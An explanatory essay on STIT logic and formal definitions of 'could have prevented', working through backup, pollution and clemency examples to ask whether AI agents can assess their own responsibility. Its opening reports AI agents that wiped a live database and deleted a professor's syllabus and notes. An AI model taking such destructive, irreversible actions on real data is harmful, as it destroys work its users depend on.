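# Can an AI agent reliably represent what it could have prevented?

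## Moments, histories and choices: the background

STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", is a family of formal logics whose basic statement is "agent i sees to it that p". Philosophers and computer scientists use it to distinguish what an agent brings about by choosing from what it leaves to other agents or to chance, and to state exactly what the agent could have done instead. In the models for these logics, time is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and an action narrows the futures that remain.

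Such distinctions now have a practical use because of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting on files, databases and other software. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), described an agent running on the model Claude Opus 5 that wiped a live database after mistaking it for a test copy, then reported that it was at fault. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* covers a similar case, in which the agent deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus and attributed the deletion to its own carelessness.

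Apologies like these suggest that the agent could have acted differently and that the files would then have survived. The suggestion may be false even where the apology sounds right. It may also be incomplete, since a developer who gives a program unlimited permissions, as in Antipov's case, could perhaps have prevented the loss too.

Whether an AI agent can reliably judge what it could have prevented depends on three questions. The first is whether "could have prevented" can be defined so that it has one meaning in a given case. The second is whether a machine can compute the judgment with the time and computing power available in real cases. The third is whether learned models, which mostly answer without evaluating any formula, get it right. The definition has to come first, because without it nobody can score a model's answer.

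### A tree of histories

In a small example, an AI maintenance agent looks after a database, and tonight it either takes a backup or skips it. At the same time, a human operator either runs a migration, which changes the structure of the database, or delays it. The migration has a fault that wipes records. Data is lost if and only if the agent skips the backup and the operator runs the migration, since the records can be restored from a backup and are never wiped if the migration doesn't run.

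A branching-time model of this case starts with moments, which are points in time at which several futures are still open. Moments are ordered from earlier to later. In *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) make this order a tree by requiring that if two different moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. The past of a moment is therefore a single line, while its future may fork. A history is one complete course of events, from the past through a moment into one of its futures. Formally, it is a maximal linearly ordered set of moments, or one whole branch of the tree.

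The picture goes back to a suggestion that Saul Kripke made to Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic, in 1958. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, traces how Prior developed it and how Richmond Thomason refined its formal side in 1970. The philosopher Nuel Belnap built the logic of agency on it, but disliked the label "branching time" because he thought that histories branch, rather than time itself.

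Four histories pass through the moment when the agent and the operator act: h1 (backup, run), h2 (backup, delay), h3 (skip, run) and h4 (skip, delay). The sentence "there will be data loss" is true on h3 and false on the other three, so it is neither true nor false at the moment alone. Logicians therefore evaluate sentences at a pair m/h, consisting of a moment and a history that passes through it. Predictions are hard to evaluate this way because nothing at the time of speaking fixes which history should count. Müller reports an argument by Belnap and Mitchell Green that marking one future as the real one denies that the future is open. A question asked after the loss avoids this problem because h3 is then the history to use.

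### Choices and independence

An agent acts by ruling out histories, and its choice is the set of histories that its action leaves open. The choices available to it at a moment form a partition, so every history through that moment belongs to exactly one choice. The maintenance agent can choose {h1, h2} (backup) or {h3, h4} (skip), and the operator can choose {h1, h3} (run) or {h2, h4} (delay). If the maintenance agent skips, it limits the future to h3 or h4 but cannot determine which one occurs.

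An action profile lists one action for each agent, and it leaves open the histories that all the listed choices share. Skip and run share only h3. In a richer model several histories might remain, for instance if a disk could fail regardless of what anyone did. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, allows calling this remainder "up to Nature", but he refuses to treat nature as another agent that sees to things. He also allows an agent to have only one choice at a moment, containing every history, and suggests that everyone who is asleep, and most people most of the time, are in this position.

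Two conditions govern choices. The first is that no agent can choose between histories that have not yet divided. If two futures divide only next week, nothing the agent does tonight can select one without the other. The second, independence of agents, matters more for questions of prevention. It requires that, however we select one available choice for each agent, at least one history lies in all the selected choices. Belnap calls this "Something Happens". The backup case has four combinations of choices, and each contains exactly one history, so the condition holds.

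Xu, in *Combinations of Stit and Actions*, illustrates independence with rock-paper-scissors, where each player can throw any sign no matter what the other throws. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, describe a case where independence fails as a condition on successful actions. Two people stand in front of a door too narrow for both, so either can walk through alone, but they cannot both walk through at once. Independence is easier to accept as a condition on choosing or trying, since both can try. Likewise, if the database could not start a migration while a backup was in progress, the profile "backup, run" would be impossible. A modeller would do better to describe the operator's option as giving the command to run, which remains possible whatever the agent does.

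None of these definitions requires an agent to be a person, though Belnap counted what programs and starter motors do as action only in a wide sense. The formal model takes the agents and their choices as given, so it leaves open whether a program really has more than one choice if its code and inputs determine its behaviour.

### Necessity and seeing to it

Logicians use the word "operator" for a symbol that forms new sentences out of old ones, which has nothing to do with the person running the migration. Three such symbols are enough for what follows. Herzig and Schwarzentruber define them by these conditions:

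- **Historical necessity.** □φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. Nothing that anyone can still do at m makes a difference to φ. The companion symbol ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one history through m.
- **Seeing to it (the Chellas operator).** [i]φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that agent i makes on h. The agent's choice guarantees φ whatever the others do.
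- **The deliberative operator.** Agent i deliberatively sees to it that φ if [i]φ is true and □φ is false. The agent's choice guarantees φ, and φ was not inevitable.

The extra clause in the deliberative operator matters because, under the Chellas operator, agents see to everything that is already inevitable. Suppose the database's only disk had died the day before, beyond recovery. Data would then be lost on all four histories, and by the Chellas condition both the agent and the operator would see to that loss, whatever they did. By the deliberative condition, neither would. The deliberative condition also blocks some inferences that the Chellas operator permits. In an example of Belnap's, someone sees to it that an injured man is bandaged. It follows that there is an injured man, but not that the person who bandaged him saw to it that there was one.

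Neither operator is more fundamental. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, point out that each can be defined using the other and necessity. For example, [i]φ holds exactly when either the agent deliberatively sees to it that φ, or φ is inevitable.

### The backup case, history by history

Here a stands for the maintenance agent, o for the human operator and p for "there is data loss". Since p is true on one history and false on three, neither p nor ¬p is inevitable. The Chellas and deliberative operators therefore coincide here for both p and ¬p.

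| History | Agent | Operator | Data | Agent sees to it that the data survive, [a]¬p | Operator sees to it that the data survive, [o]¬p | Either one alone sees to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | backup | run | survive | yes | no | no |
| h2 | backup | delay | survive | yes | yes | no |
| h3 | skip | run | lost | no | no | no |
| h4 | skip | delay | survive | no | yes | no |

On h1 the agent's choice is {h1, h2}, and the data survive on both histories, so the agent sees to it that they survive. The operator's choice is {h1, h3}, which leaves the loss on h3 possible, and the agent's backup prevents it. On h2 the agent and the operator each take a precaution that guarantees survival on its own. On h4 the roles in h1 are reversed, since the agent skips the backup, which leaves the loss possible, and the operator's delay prevents it.

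An incident review would be about h3, the history on which the data are lost. For the agent to have seen to it that the data were lost, its choice would have had to guarantee the loss whatever the operator did. Its choice was {h3, h4}, and the data survive on h4, so [a]p is false. The operator did not see to the loss either, because its choice, {h1, h3}, includes h1, on which there is a backup. Only the pair together saw to it, since Herzig and Schwarzentruber define a group's choice as the overlap of its members' choices, and skip and run overlap only on h3.

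The agent did not see to the loss, but at the same moment it had the choice {h1, h2} available, and the data survive on every history in that choice. In symbols, ◇[a]¬p is true at m/h3. The operator could also have ruled out the loss by delaying.

Müller describes the STIT analysis of refraining, on which an agent refrains from seeing to φ if it sees to it that it does not see to φ. On h3, the agent could have guaranteed that the data survived, and by skipping it made certain that it did not guarantee this. It therefore refrained from protecting the data. It also refrained on h4, where nothing went wrong. The agent did the same thing on both histories, and the outcomes differ only because of what the operator did.

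The calculation used one moment and no tree. That is legitimate as long as the formulas contain no operators for time. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019), a paper on proof methods for these logics, drops the branching structure for this reason and keeps only single moments of choice. Cases in which an agent acts, watches and acts again require the tree.

### Origins and axioms

Belnap traces the logic of doing to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100, and credits Brian Chellas with the first modern version with an explicit semantics, in 1969. Chellas counted an agent as seeing to φ if φ holds in all the worlds under that agent's control, and he used this only inside a theory of commands. His operator lacked independence of agents, so the one now named after him is a later, related operator. Franz von Kutschera had worked out most of the remaining ideas by 1986.

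In 1988 Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced "seeing to it that" as a standard form for sentences about agency. By their test, a sentence attributes an action to someone only if it can be paraphrased as that person's seeing to something. "The agent skipped the backup" passes on h3, while "the agent lost the data" does not. Under their achievement operator, a present result is the agent's doing if some earlier choice of the agent guaranteed it and the result was not already certain. In 1995 John Horty and Belnap simplified this operator into the Chellas and deliberative forms, which start from the moment of choice and concern what follows. *Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) uses the framework to analyse what an agent ought to do.

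Ming Xu supplied the axioms, which Balbiani and colleagues set out. Necessity and each agent's [i] obey the laws of S5, a standard modal logic in which, among other things, whatever is necessary is true. Whatever is inevitable, every agent sees to: □φ → [i]φ. And independence of agents becomes a formula, here for two agents:

(◇[a]φ ∧ ◇[o]ψ) → ◇([a]φ ∧ [o]ψ)

If the agent can see to φ and the operator can see to ψ, there is a history on which both happen. Xu proved that these axioms yield exactly the logic's valid formulas.

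The independence axiom implies that if one agent has a choice that rules out an outcome, no other agent has a choice at that moment that forces it. If the agent could have guaranteed that the data survived, and the operator could have guaranteed that they were lost, then by the axiom there would be a history on which both did so. Since whatever an agent sees to is true, the data would both survive and be lost on that history, which is impossible.

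A less welcome consequence is that no agent can make another agent do anything within a single moment. Herzig and colleagues show that if i sees to it that j sees to it that φ, then φ was already inevitable. For example, the operator cannot see to it, in one moment, that the agent guarantees the data's survival unless that survival is already certain. A model of one program giving orders to another therefore has to place the order and the response at successive moments, with the response still open when the order is given.

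### The principle of alternate possibilities

The phrase "could have done otherwise" connects these models with responsibility, but it is ambiguous. On h1 the agent sees to it that the data survive. It could not have seen to the opposite, because its only other action was to skip, which only risks the loss. Belnap uses a case of this shape to show that seeing to something does not imply that one could have seen to its negation. Müller explains that a weaker alternative is always present with the deliberative operator, because an agent who deliberatively sees to φ had some other choice by which it would have refrained from seeing to φ.

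Philosophers have traditionally tied the phrase to blame. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, named the "principle of alternate possibilities" and gave it its usual wording: a person is "morally responsible for what he has done only if he could ...". The same thought lies behind everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). Frankfurt stated the principle to reject it, using examples in which someone acts for his own reasons, unaware that he has no alternative. He also noted that philosophers disagree about what the principle means.

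On h3, the maintenance agent meets the principle's condition for skipping the backup, since it skipped the backup and could have taken it. The principle does not cover the loss of the data, because it is about what someone has done, and the agent alone did not lose the data. Holding the agent answerable for the loss requires a condition on outcomes as well as on actions.

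## Writing down "could have prevented"

Logicians have proposed two conditions of this kind. Both require that the outcome happened. The guarantee reading adds that the agent had an action that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did. The others-fixed reading adds that the others' actual actions did not by themselves ensure the outcome, so the agent could have avoided it without anyone else acting differently.

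For the maintenance agent on h3, the two readings give the same answer. A backup would have saved the data whether the operator ran the migration or delayed it, so it would have saved the data given that the operator ran it. In other cases the readings give different answers, so an agent could truthfully say both that it could have prevented an outcome and that it could not.

### An alternative that works whatever the others do

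Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turned the guarantee reading into a logical operator, B. They begin with a shooting in California in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather on two charges. The first was possession of a firearm, which was illegal for him because of an earlier conviction, so he guaranteed the violation by having the gun. The second, which B is meant for, was child endangerment. Nothing he did forced the girl's death, but on Naumov and Tao's account he could have prevented it by keeping the gun in a safe place.

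Their models are games in which all agents act once, at the same time. A play consists of an action profile and an outcome, and one profile may allow several outcomes. The shooting has three possible plays: the grandfather hides the gun and the girl lives, he leaves it exposed and she lives, or he leaves it exposed and she dies. A coalition is any set of agents. Coalition C is to blame for φ on a given play, written B_C φ, if

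1. φ is true on that play, and
2. the members of C have a combination of actions such that φ is false on every play in which they carry it out.

Plays do the same work as histories through a single moment. If [C]φ means that the joint choice of group C guarantees φ, the condition in the notation of STIT logic is

B_C φ = φ ∧ ◇[C]¬φ

On h3 this holds for the maintenance agent alone and for the operator alone, since each had an action that ruled out the loss.

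The match with STIT is not exact, because the original games allow an action profile to have no outcome. A coalition could then "prevent" anything, even a logical truth, by ending the game. A follow-up, *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), rules this out by requiring every profile to have at least one outcome, which matches Belnap's condition that something happens.

Jiang and Naumov (2025) use the same condition in *Higher-Order Responsibility* and call it counterfactual responsibility. Below, both that term and an unqualified "could have prevented" refer to the guarantee reading.

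Naumov and Tao proved that a short list of axioms yields exactly the valid formulas about B and necessity. Four of the axioms show how B behaves.

The None to Blame axiom is that the empty coalition is never to blame. It has no members who could act differently, so it cannot rule out the actual play, on which φ is true. Joint Responsibility concerns two coalitions with no members in common. If one is to blame for φ on some play, the other is to blame for ψ on some play (perhaps a different one), and at least one of φ and ψ is true on the actual play, then the two together are to blame for "φ or ψ". No one belongs to both coalitions, so both can take their preventive actions at once. For example, if a maintenance agent can rule out data loss and a network team can rule out an outage, the agent and the team together are to blame whenever either occurs.

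Under the Blame for Cause axiom, if φ cannot be true without ψ, and φ is true, then a coalition to blame for ψ is also to blame for φ. The name is loose, because the axiom requires only this implication, not causation. For example, losing the customer records implies losing data, so anyone who could have prevented all data loss could have prevented the loss of the records. The converse fails, because someone who could have protected the records might not have been able to protect the other data.

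The fairness axiom has the largest consequences for self-assessment. If a coalition is to blame for φ on one play, it is to blame for φ on every play on which φ is true. This is because the second condition concerns only the available actions, which are the same on every play. What the others did affects blame only by affecting whether φ happened.

### An alternative that works given what the others did

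Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, needed a formula for "could have prevented" in order to define regret, which on their analysis involves knowing that one could have prevented something unwelcome. Their formula, with −C for everyone outside the group C, is

CHP_C φ = φ ∧ ¬[−C]φ

So φ is true, and the others do not see to it that φ. Lorini and Schwarzentruber explain that the second condition means the members of C had another joint action under which φ would now be false, given what the others chose.

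They illustrate this with two people who look after a plant. The plant dies if both water it, because that is too much water, and it also dies if neither does. Suppose both water it. Given that the other person watered, each could have saved the plant by doing nothing, so on the others-fixed reading each could have prevented its death. On the guarantee reading neither could, because watering kills the plant if the other person waters too, and doing nothing kills it if the other person also does nothing.

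The explanation fits the formula only if a complete action profile leaves exactly one history open, as Lorini and Schwarzentruber's models assume. It no longer fits when outcomes depend on chance. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle and it shatters. In the paper's model, a throw may or may not break the bottle. Billy's throw therefore did not ensure that the bottle would shatter, so the formula is true of Suzy. But if Suzy had held back, Billy's rock might have shattered it anyway. With chance in the model, the formula establishes only that the bottle might have survived, and even an agent with no alternative can satisfy it.

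The formula also differs in kind from operator B. Naumov and Tao built B on coalition logic, which describes what groups can bring about, and added only the fact that the outcome happened. Lorini and Schwarzentruber point out that coalition logic cannot express their formula, because the formula describes what the others are actually doing. A STIT language is suitable for describing this.

Two of the laws that Lorini and Schwarzentruber list for their operator fail as printed. The first implies that an agent who could have prevented φ could also have prevented "φ or ψ", for any ψ. But although the maintenance agent could have prevented the loss on h3, nobody could have prevented "the data are lost or they are not". The second implies that anyone who could have prevented "φ and ψ" could have prevented each part separately, when preventing just one part is enough to prevent the conjunction.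 The law they prove in full does hold. If a group could have prevented an outcome, so could any larger group containing it.

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao reproduce the others-fixed formula correctly but explain it as the condition that everyone outside C "had no strategy to force" φ. That condition would be φ ∧ ¬◇[−C]φ, which is stronger because it also considers actions the others could have chosen but did not. Lorini and Schwarzentruber explain their formula only in terms of what the others chose. A programmer who worked from Naumov and Tao's explanation would implement the stronger test, which gives a different answer in one of the cases below.

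### Where the readings agree and where they part

Whoever could have prevented an outcome on the guarantee reading could also have prevented it on the others-fixed reading. To prove this, suppose that φ is true on the actual history and that group C had an available choice in which φ is false on every history. By independence of agents, this choice shares at least one history with the choice the others actually made. Since φ is false on that history, the others' choice did not ensure φ, so the condition for the others-fixed reading is met.

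The proof depends on independence. In the earlier variant, the database cannot start a migration during a backup. If a modeller recorded this by deleting h1, the agent would still have had an action, taking the backup, that guaranteed the data's survival. But the operator's choice to run the migration would contain only h3, so it would ensure the loss by itself. The agent could then have prevented the loss on the guarantee reading but not on the others-fixed reading. Describing the operator's action as giving the command to run the migration, as suggested earlier, restores the implication from the first reading to the second.

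The converse implication fails even with independence, as the plant example showed. A series of river pollution cases makes the pattern easier to see. Jiang and Naumov, adapting an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, consider two factories, A and B, that may dump a pollutant into a river. It takes 15 kg to kill the fish. Each factory dumps either its entire stock or nothing, and both decide at the same time. The table gives the results when the fish die. Its last column covers deliberatively seeing to the death, which means making a choice that guarantees it when it was not inevitable.

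| Stocks of A and B | Who dumps | Could have prevented the death, guarantee reading | Could have prevented the death, others-fixed reading | Sees to the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | both | A | A | A |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | both | A and B | A and B | neither |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | both | neither | neither | A and B |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | only A | neither | A | A |

When factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, A could have kept the fish alive by not dumping, because B's 10 kg is too little to kill them. B could not have saved them, because A's 20 kg is lethal by itself. When each factory has 10 kg, the fish die only if both dump, so either factory could have saved them by not dumping. This case has the same structure as the backup case on h3.

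If each factory has 20 kg of pollutant, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump. If both dump, neither could have prevented the deaths on the others-fixed reading either, since each factory's pollutant was enough to kill the fish by itself. Jiang and Naumov call such a case, in which nobody is counterfactually responsible, a responsibility gap.

The readings disagree when only A dumps. On the others-fixed reading, A could have prevented the fish's death, because the fish would have lived if A had held back. On the guarantee reading, A could not have prevented it, because B might have dumped. Jiang and Naumov accept this result and count the plays with a single polluter as part of the gap.

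Naumov and Tao's paraphrase gives the wrong answer for this case. B could force the fish's death by dumping, so on the paraphrase A could not have prevented it. The paraphrase is strictly between the two readings in strength. It agrees with the others-fixed reading about the plant, since neither person can force the plant to die, and with the guarantee reading about the lone polluter.

### The smallest group that could have prevented it

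The two readings coincide for the group of all agents as long as chance plays no part. Together, the agents could have prevented any outcome that was not inevitable. In the case of 20 kg each, the two factories could have kept the fish alive by agreeing not to dump.

Attributing the outcome to a group requires deciding who belongs in it. On both readings, adding members to a group never removes its ability to prevent something. On the guarantee reading, the original members can still prevent it whatever the new members do, and on the others-fixed reading they can prevent it if the new members act as they actually did. So if the maintenance agent could have prevented the loss, a group of the agent and a receptionist in another city could have too.

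The standard remedy, which Jiang and Naumov describe, is to hold only a minimal group responsible, meaning one that could have prevented the outcome when no smaller group within it could. This excludes the receptionist. Naumov and Tao decided against this condition in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, arguing that people do not use the word "blame" so strictly. They cite a headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese, which does not imply that no millennial likes American cheese. They may be right about ordinary speech, but without the minimality condition, an incident review could implicate anyone.

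There can be more than one minimal group. In an example that Naumov and Tao take from research in psychology, a salsa team can compete only if Alice and at least one of her three partners turn up, and nobody does. None of the four could have got the team into the competition alone, but all four together could have. The minimality condition narrows this to three groups, each made up of Alice and one partner. Alice belongs to all three, which fits the intuition that her absence mattered most, but the condition doesn't distinguish between the partners.

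A minimal group may also include somebody who did nothing wrong. When only A dumps its 20 kg, the minimal group on the guarantee reading is the pair, which includes B even though B kept its pollutant out of the river. On the others-fixed reading, the minimal group is A alone. Jiang and Naumov raise a more general worry that spreading responsibility over several members of a group can create a "circle of blame" in which each member blames the next.

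### Failing to prevent and bringing about

The last column of the table differs from both readings of "could have prevented". With 10 kg each, both factories could have prevented the death, but neither saw to it. With 20 kg each and both dumping, both saw to the death and neither could have prevented it, as in a firing squad where every shot guarantees the prisoner's death and no shooter can save the prisoner by holding fire. Naumov and Tao (2023) treat seeing to an outcome and being counterfactually responsible for it as two forms of responsibility, and ask whether either can be defined in terms of the other.

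Counterfactual responsibility can be defined from seeing to it. With ST_i for "agent i deliberatively sees to it that", agent i is counterfactually responsible for φ exactly when

φ ∧ ST_i ¬ST_i ¬φ

The formula means that φ happened and the agent refrained from seeing to it that φ did not happen. On both h3 and h4, the maintenance agent refrained from protecting the data. The data survived on h4, so the first half of the formula is false there and there is no loss for the agent to be responsible for.

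To prove this for a single moment, suppose φ is true and the agent had an alternative that ruled φ out. Its actual choice contains the actual history, on which φ is true, so the agent does not see to ¬φ on any history in that choice. Under the alternative it would have seen to ¬φ, so its not doing so was avoidable. These two facts satisfy both clauses of the deliberative operator. Conversely, if the agent deliberatively refrained from seeing to ¬φ, then it does see to ¬φ on some history, and its choice on that history is the alternative that the guarantee reading requires.

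Seeing to an outcome, however, cannot be defined in terms of counterfactual responsibility and knowledge. Naumov and Tao compare two games in which a single agent, Alice, has three actions. X guarantees p, Z leaves p to chance, and Y works like X in the first game and like Z in the second. In both games Alice does Y, and p comes true. She sees to p only in the first game, where Y guarantees it. She is not counterfactually responsible for p in either game, because none of her actions rules p out. Naumov and Tao prove that every formula built from counterfactual responsibility and knowledge has the same truth value on this play in both games, so no such formula can mean "Alice sees to p".

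So "I could have prevented it" carries less information in an agent's incident report than it may seem to. When its neighbour dumped 10 kg, factory A could truthfully say it whether A had dumped 20 kg, which was lethal on its own, or 10 kg, which was not. A complete account of what A saw to, including what it refrained from, would distinguish the two cases and also show what A could have prevented.

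### Action types and causal tests

Even "seeing to it" is a poor guide to who caused what. Suppose Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, stands frozen with fear. Alice's choice did not guarantee Dan's death, because Beth might have intervened, so in STIT logic Alice did not see to it that he died, even though she killed him. "Could have prevented" does not single out Alice as the cause either, since on both readings it is true of Beth and also of Alice, who could have held her fire.

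Part of the difficulty is that STIT logic represents a choice only as a set of histories, which doesn't indicate what the agent is doing. Some refinements therefore label each choice with an action type, such as "Alice's shooting" or "Beth's standing still". One of them also records which action types oppose, or interfere with, which others. For example, hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting. The expected results of an action are those that follow whenever the agent performs it unopposed. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shooting but not of Beth's standing still, which distinguishes the killer from the bystander.

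With action types in the language, logicians can also write down two tests for causation that lawyers use. One is the but-for test, which an action passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. The formal version requires that the outcome happened and that every other action open to the agent, combined with what the others actually did, would have avoided it. This is stricter than the others-fixed reading, which requires only that some other action would have avoided it. The two conditions agree if an agent has just two actions, as they do throughout the table. They differ if factory A can dump 20 kg, 16 kg or nothing while B dumps nothing. After dumping 20 kg, A could have prevented the fish's death by dumping nothing. But dumping 16 kg would also have killed them, so dumping 20 kg fails the formal but-for test.

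The but-for test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If both factories dump 20 kg, neither dumping is necessary for the fish to die, so neither counts as a cause. Lawyers developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", for such cases. An action passes if it belongs to a set of performed actions that guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so if any action were removed. Each factory's dumping of 20 kg forms such a set on its own, so both pass. If each dumps 10 kg, the two dumpings form one set, and both pass again. If A dumps 20 kg and B dumps 10 kg, only A's action passes, because it is sufficient alone and B's can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee.

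If chance plays no part and the outcome was not inevitable, at least one action passes the NESS test. The agents' actions together guarantee the outcome, and at least one remains after the superfluous ones are removed. An incident review that must find a contributor will therefore find one, but that contributor may not have been able to prevent the outcome. When both factories dump 20 kg, each contributed to the death, and neither could have prevented it.

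Causal tests may also miss agents who merely fail to act. The refinement with opposing counts an agent as causally responsible only if the outcome was also an expected result of its action. If the maintenance agent skips a backup, the data still survive if the operator delays the migration. Unless the modeller treats that delay as interference with the skipping, data loss is therefore not an expected result of skipping the backup, and the agent did not cause the loss on h3, even though it could have prevented it. An agent that answers "did I cause this?" when asked "could I have prevented this?" may well be wrong.

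### Which reading an agent should use about itself

The main advantage of the guarantee reading is that an agent can apply it without knowing what anybody else did. The Fairness axiom makes the answer the same on every history where the outcome happens, so the agent could have worked it out beforehand. The reading also avoids some of the unfairness of hindsight. In rock-paper-scissors, which Lorini and Schwarzentruber use to illustrate regret, a player who shows rock and loses to paper could have won with scissors, so on the others-fixed reading the player could have prevented the defeat. But no sign was safe when the player had to choose, so an agent that drew lessons from every such defeat would be learning from noise.

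The guarantee reading's main weakness is that it excuses too much. The sole polluter of the river can truthfully say that it could not have guaranteed the fish's survival. Software agents rarely work alone, and many people and programs may be able to damage the same files. Suppose an administrator could have wiped both the database and its backups that night but did not. Adding this administrator to the model changes the answer for h3, because taking the backup no longer guarantees that the data survive. On the guarantee reading, the agent then could not have prevented the loss, although nothing about the loss itself has changed. A modeller could clear almost any agent this way by listing everything that others might conceivably have done.

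The others-fixed reading avoids this problem because it holds fixed the fact that the administrator did nothing. It is also closer to what people usually want to know after an incident, which is whether a different action would have saved the data in the circumstances as they were. But it requires an accurate record of what everyone else did and a model in which chance does not decide the outcome. It also assumes that the others would have acted the same way if the agent had acted differently. This is plausible when everyone acts at once, but much less so when an operator deciding whether to start the migration can see that no backup has run.

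Neither reading is right for every purpose, so an agent would do better to state which one its answer relies on. An investigator can compare the claim "A backup would have saved the data, given that the migration ran" with the logs. The claim "A backup would have saved the data whatever anyone else did" is stronger, and checking it requires a list of everyone who had access.

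## When nobody could have prevented it, and other hard cases

A carefully designed procedure can still have a responsibility gap. In many US states, a governor can spare a prisoner on death row only if a clemency board supports the petition. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine that the board and the governor decide at the same time, that both refuse, and that a DNA test later shows the prisoner was innocent.

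This case has the same structure as the one in which two factories each have 20 kg of pollutant and both dump it, except that here the board and the governor both refuse the petition. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival by supporting the petition, because the governor might still have refused. Nor could the governor have guaranteed it, because the board might still have refused. On both readings, neither could have prevented the execution, although each saw to it.

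### Taking turns

In practice the board decides first, and the governor knows the result. An agent that knows what others have done may be able to guarantee outcomes it could not guarantee before, so the definition has to cover processes with several steps. An agent is counterfactually responsible in such a process if the outcome happened and, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever the others did. A strategy is a plan that specifies what the agent will do at every point where it may have to act.

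Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, finds the points that are safe for an agent by working backwards from the end of the game. Every ending without the outcome is safe. An earlier point is safe if the agent moves there and at least one option leads to a safe point, or if someone else moves there and every option leads to one. The agent is responsible if play passed through a point that was safe for it and the outcome still happened.

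Suppose factory B decides after seeing what factory A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because by then the fish's survival depended only on B. When both decided at once, nobody was responsible in this case. Taking turns therefore removes one of the three action profiles in the gap. The two in which A dumps remain, because A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival when B might have dumped later, and B could not save the fish once A had dumped. Jiang and Naumov, in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, compare this use of order to yield signs and right-of-way rules, which make it possible to name the driver responsible for a crash.

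The clemency gap shrinks in the same way but does not disappear. If the board supports the petition and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board can truthfully say that the governor might have refused anyway. If the governor decided first, the same gap would remain with their roles exchanged.

In other cases, choosing in the right order removes the gap completely. Jiang and Naumov describe a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man in the same colour, but the three turn up in red, white and blue. If they chose independently, nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible when the team fails. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are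 responsible.

### When several agents could each have prevented it

Jiang and Naumov call it "diffusion" when two or more agents are each counterfactually responsible. Examples are the backup case on h3 and the river case when each factory dumps 10 kg. If diffusion exists when all the agents act at once, having them take turns cannot remove it, because any action that guarantees safety when they act at once also guarantees it when they take turns.

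When responsibility is diffused among several agents, each may leave prevention to the others beforehand and blame them afterwards. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of a bill that fails because the US president vetoes it and Congress doesn't override the veto. Both are responsible, because the president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao proved that when agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, a process can avoid diffusion for every possible result only if, on each path, some agent at some point gains the power to choose any result. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

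A process that singles out one agent as responsible may still single out one who was not at fault. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind him. In their model, the cars collide whenever he brakes, whatever the lorry driver does, because the lorry is too heavy to stop in time. The driver who braked is therefore the only person counterfactually responsible, since only he had the power to avoid the crash, even though he was trying to obey the law.

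An agent can still judge what it could have prevented when responsibility is diffuse. On h3, the maintenance agent can truthfully say that it could have prevented the loss, even if the operator can say the same. Diffuse responsibility causes difficulty only when someone has to divide the blame.

### Responsibility for the gap

Counting a second form of responsibility can narrow a gap. In a process with several steps, Shi holds an agent responsible for seeing to an outcome if the agent could guarantee that outcome at every point along the actual history and took the step that removed the last chance of avoiding it. A board that decides first and refuses meets both conditions. Shi proved that with two agents, at least one is responsible in one of the two ways for any outcome that happens but was not inevitable.

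With three agents this can fail. Shi's example is Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana. By 2014 the governor supported clemency for Beach, but the state's board had made clear that it would refuse. Legislators then introduced a bill that would let the governor act without the board. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible in either way for keeping Beach in prison. The board would have removed his last chance, but it could not have guaranteed from the outset that he would stay in prison, because the legislature might have passed the bill. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

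In the version where the bill fails, the legislature could still have prevented the gap. Passing the bill would have left the decision to the governor, who would then have been responsible for a refusal. This is second-order responsibility, the ability to prevent a situation in which the outcome happens and nobody is responsible for it. The board has it too, since recommending clemency would also have left the decision to the governor.

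The idea extends to any order. For an outcome φ, let

G₀ = φ

G_d = G_{d−1} ∧ "no agent could have prevented G_{d−1}"

An agent is d-order responsible for φ if G_{d−1} is true and the agent could have prevented it. First-order responsibility is then ordinary counterfactual responsibility, and G₁ is the ordinary gap.

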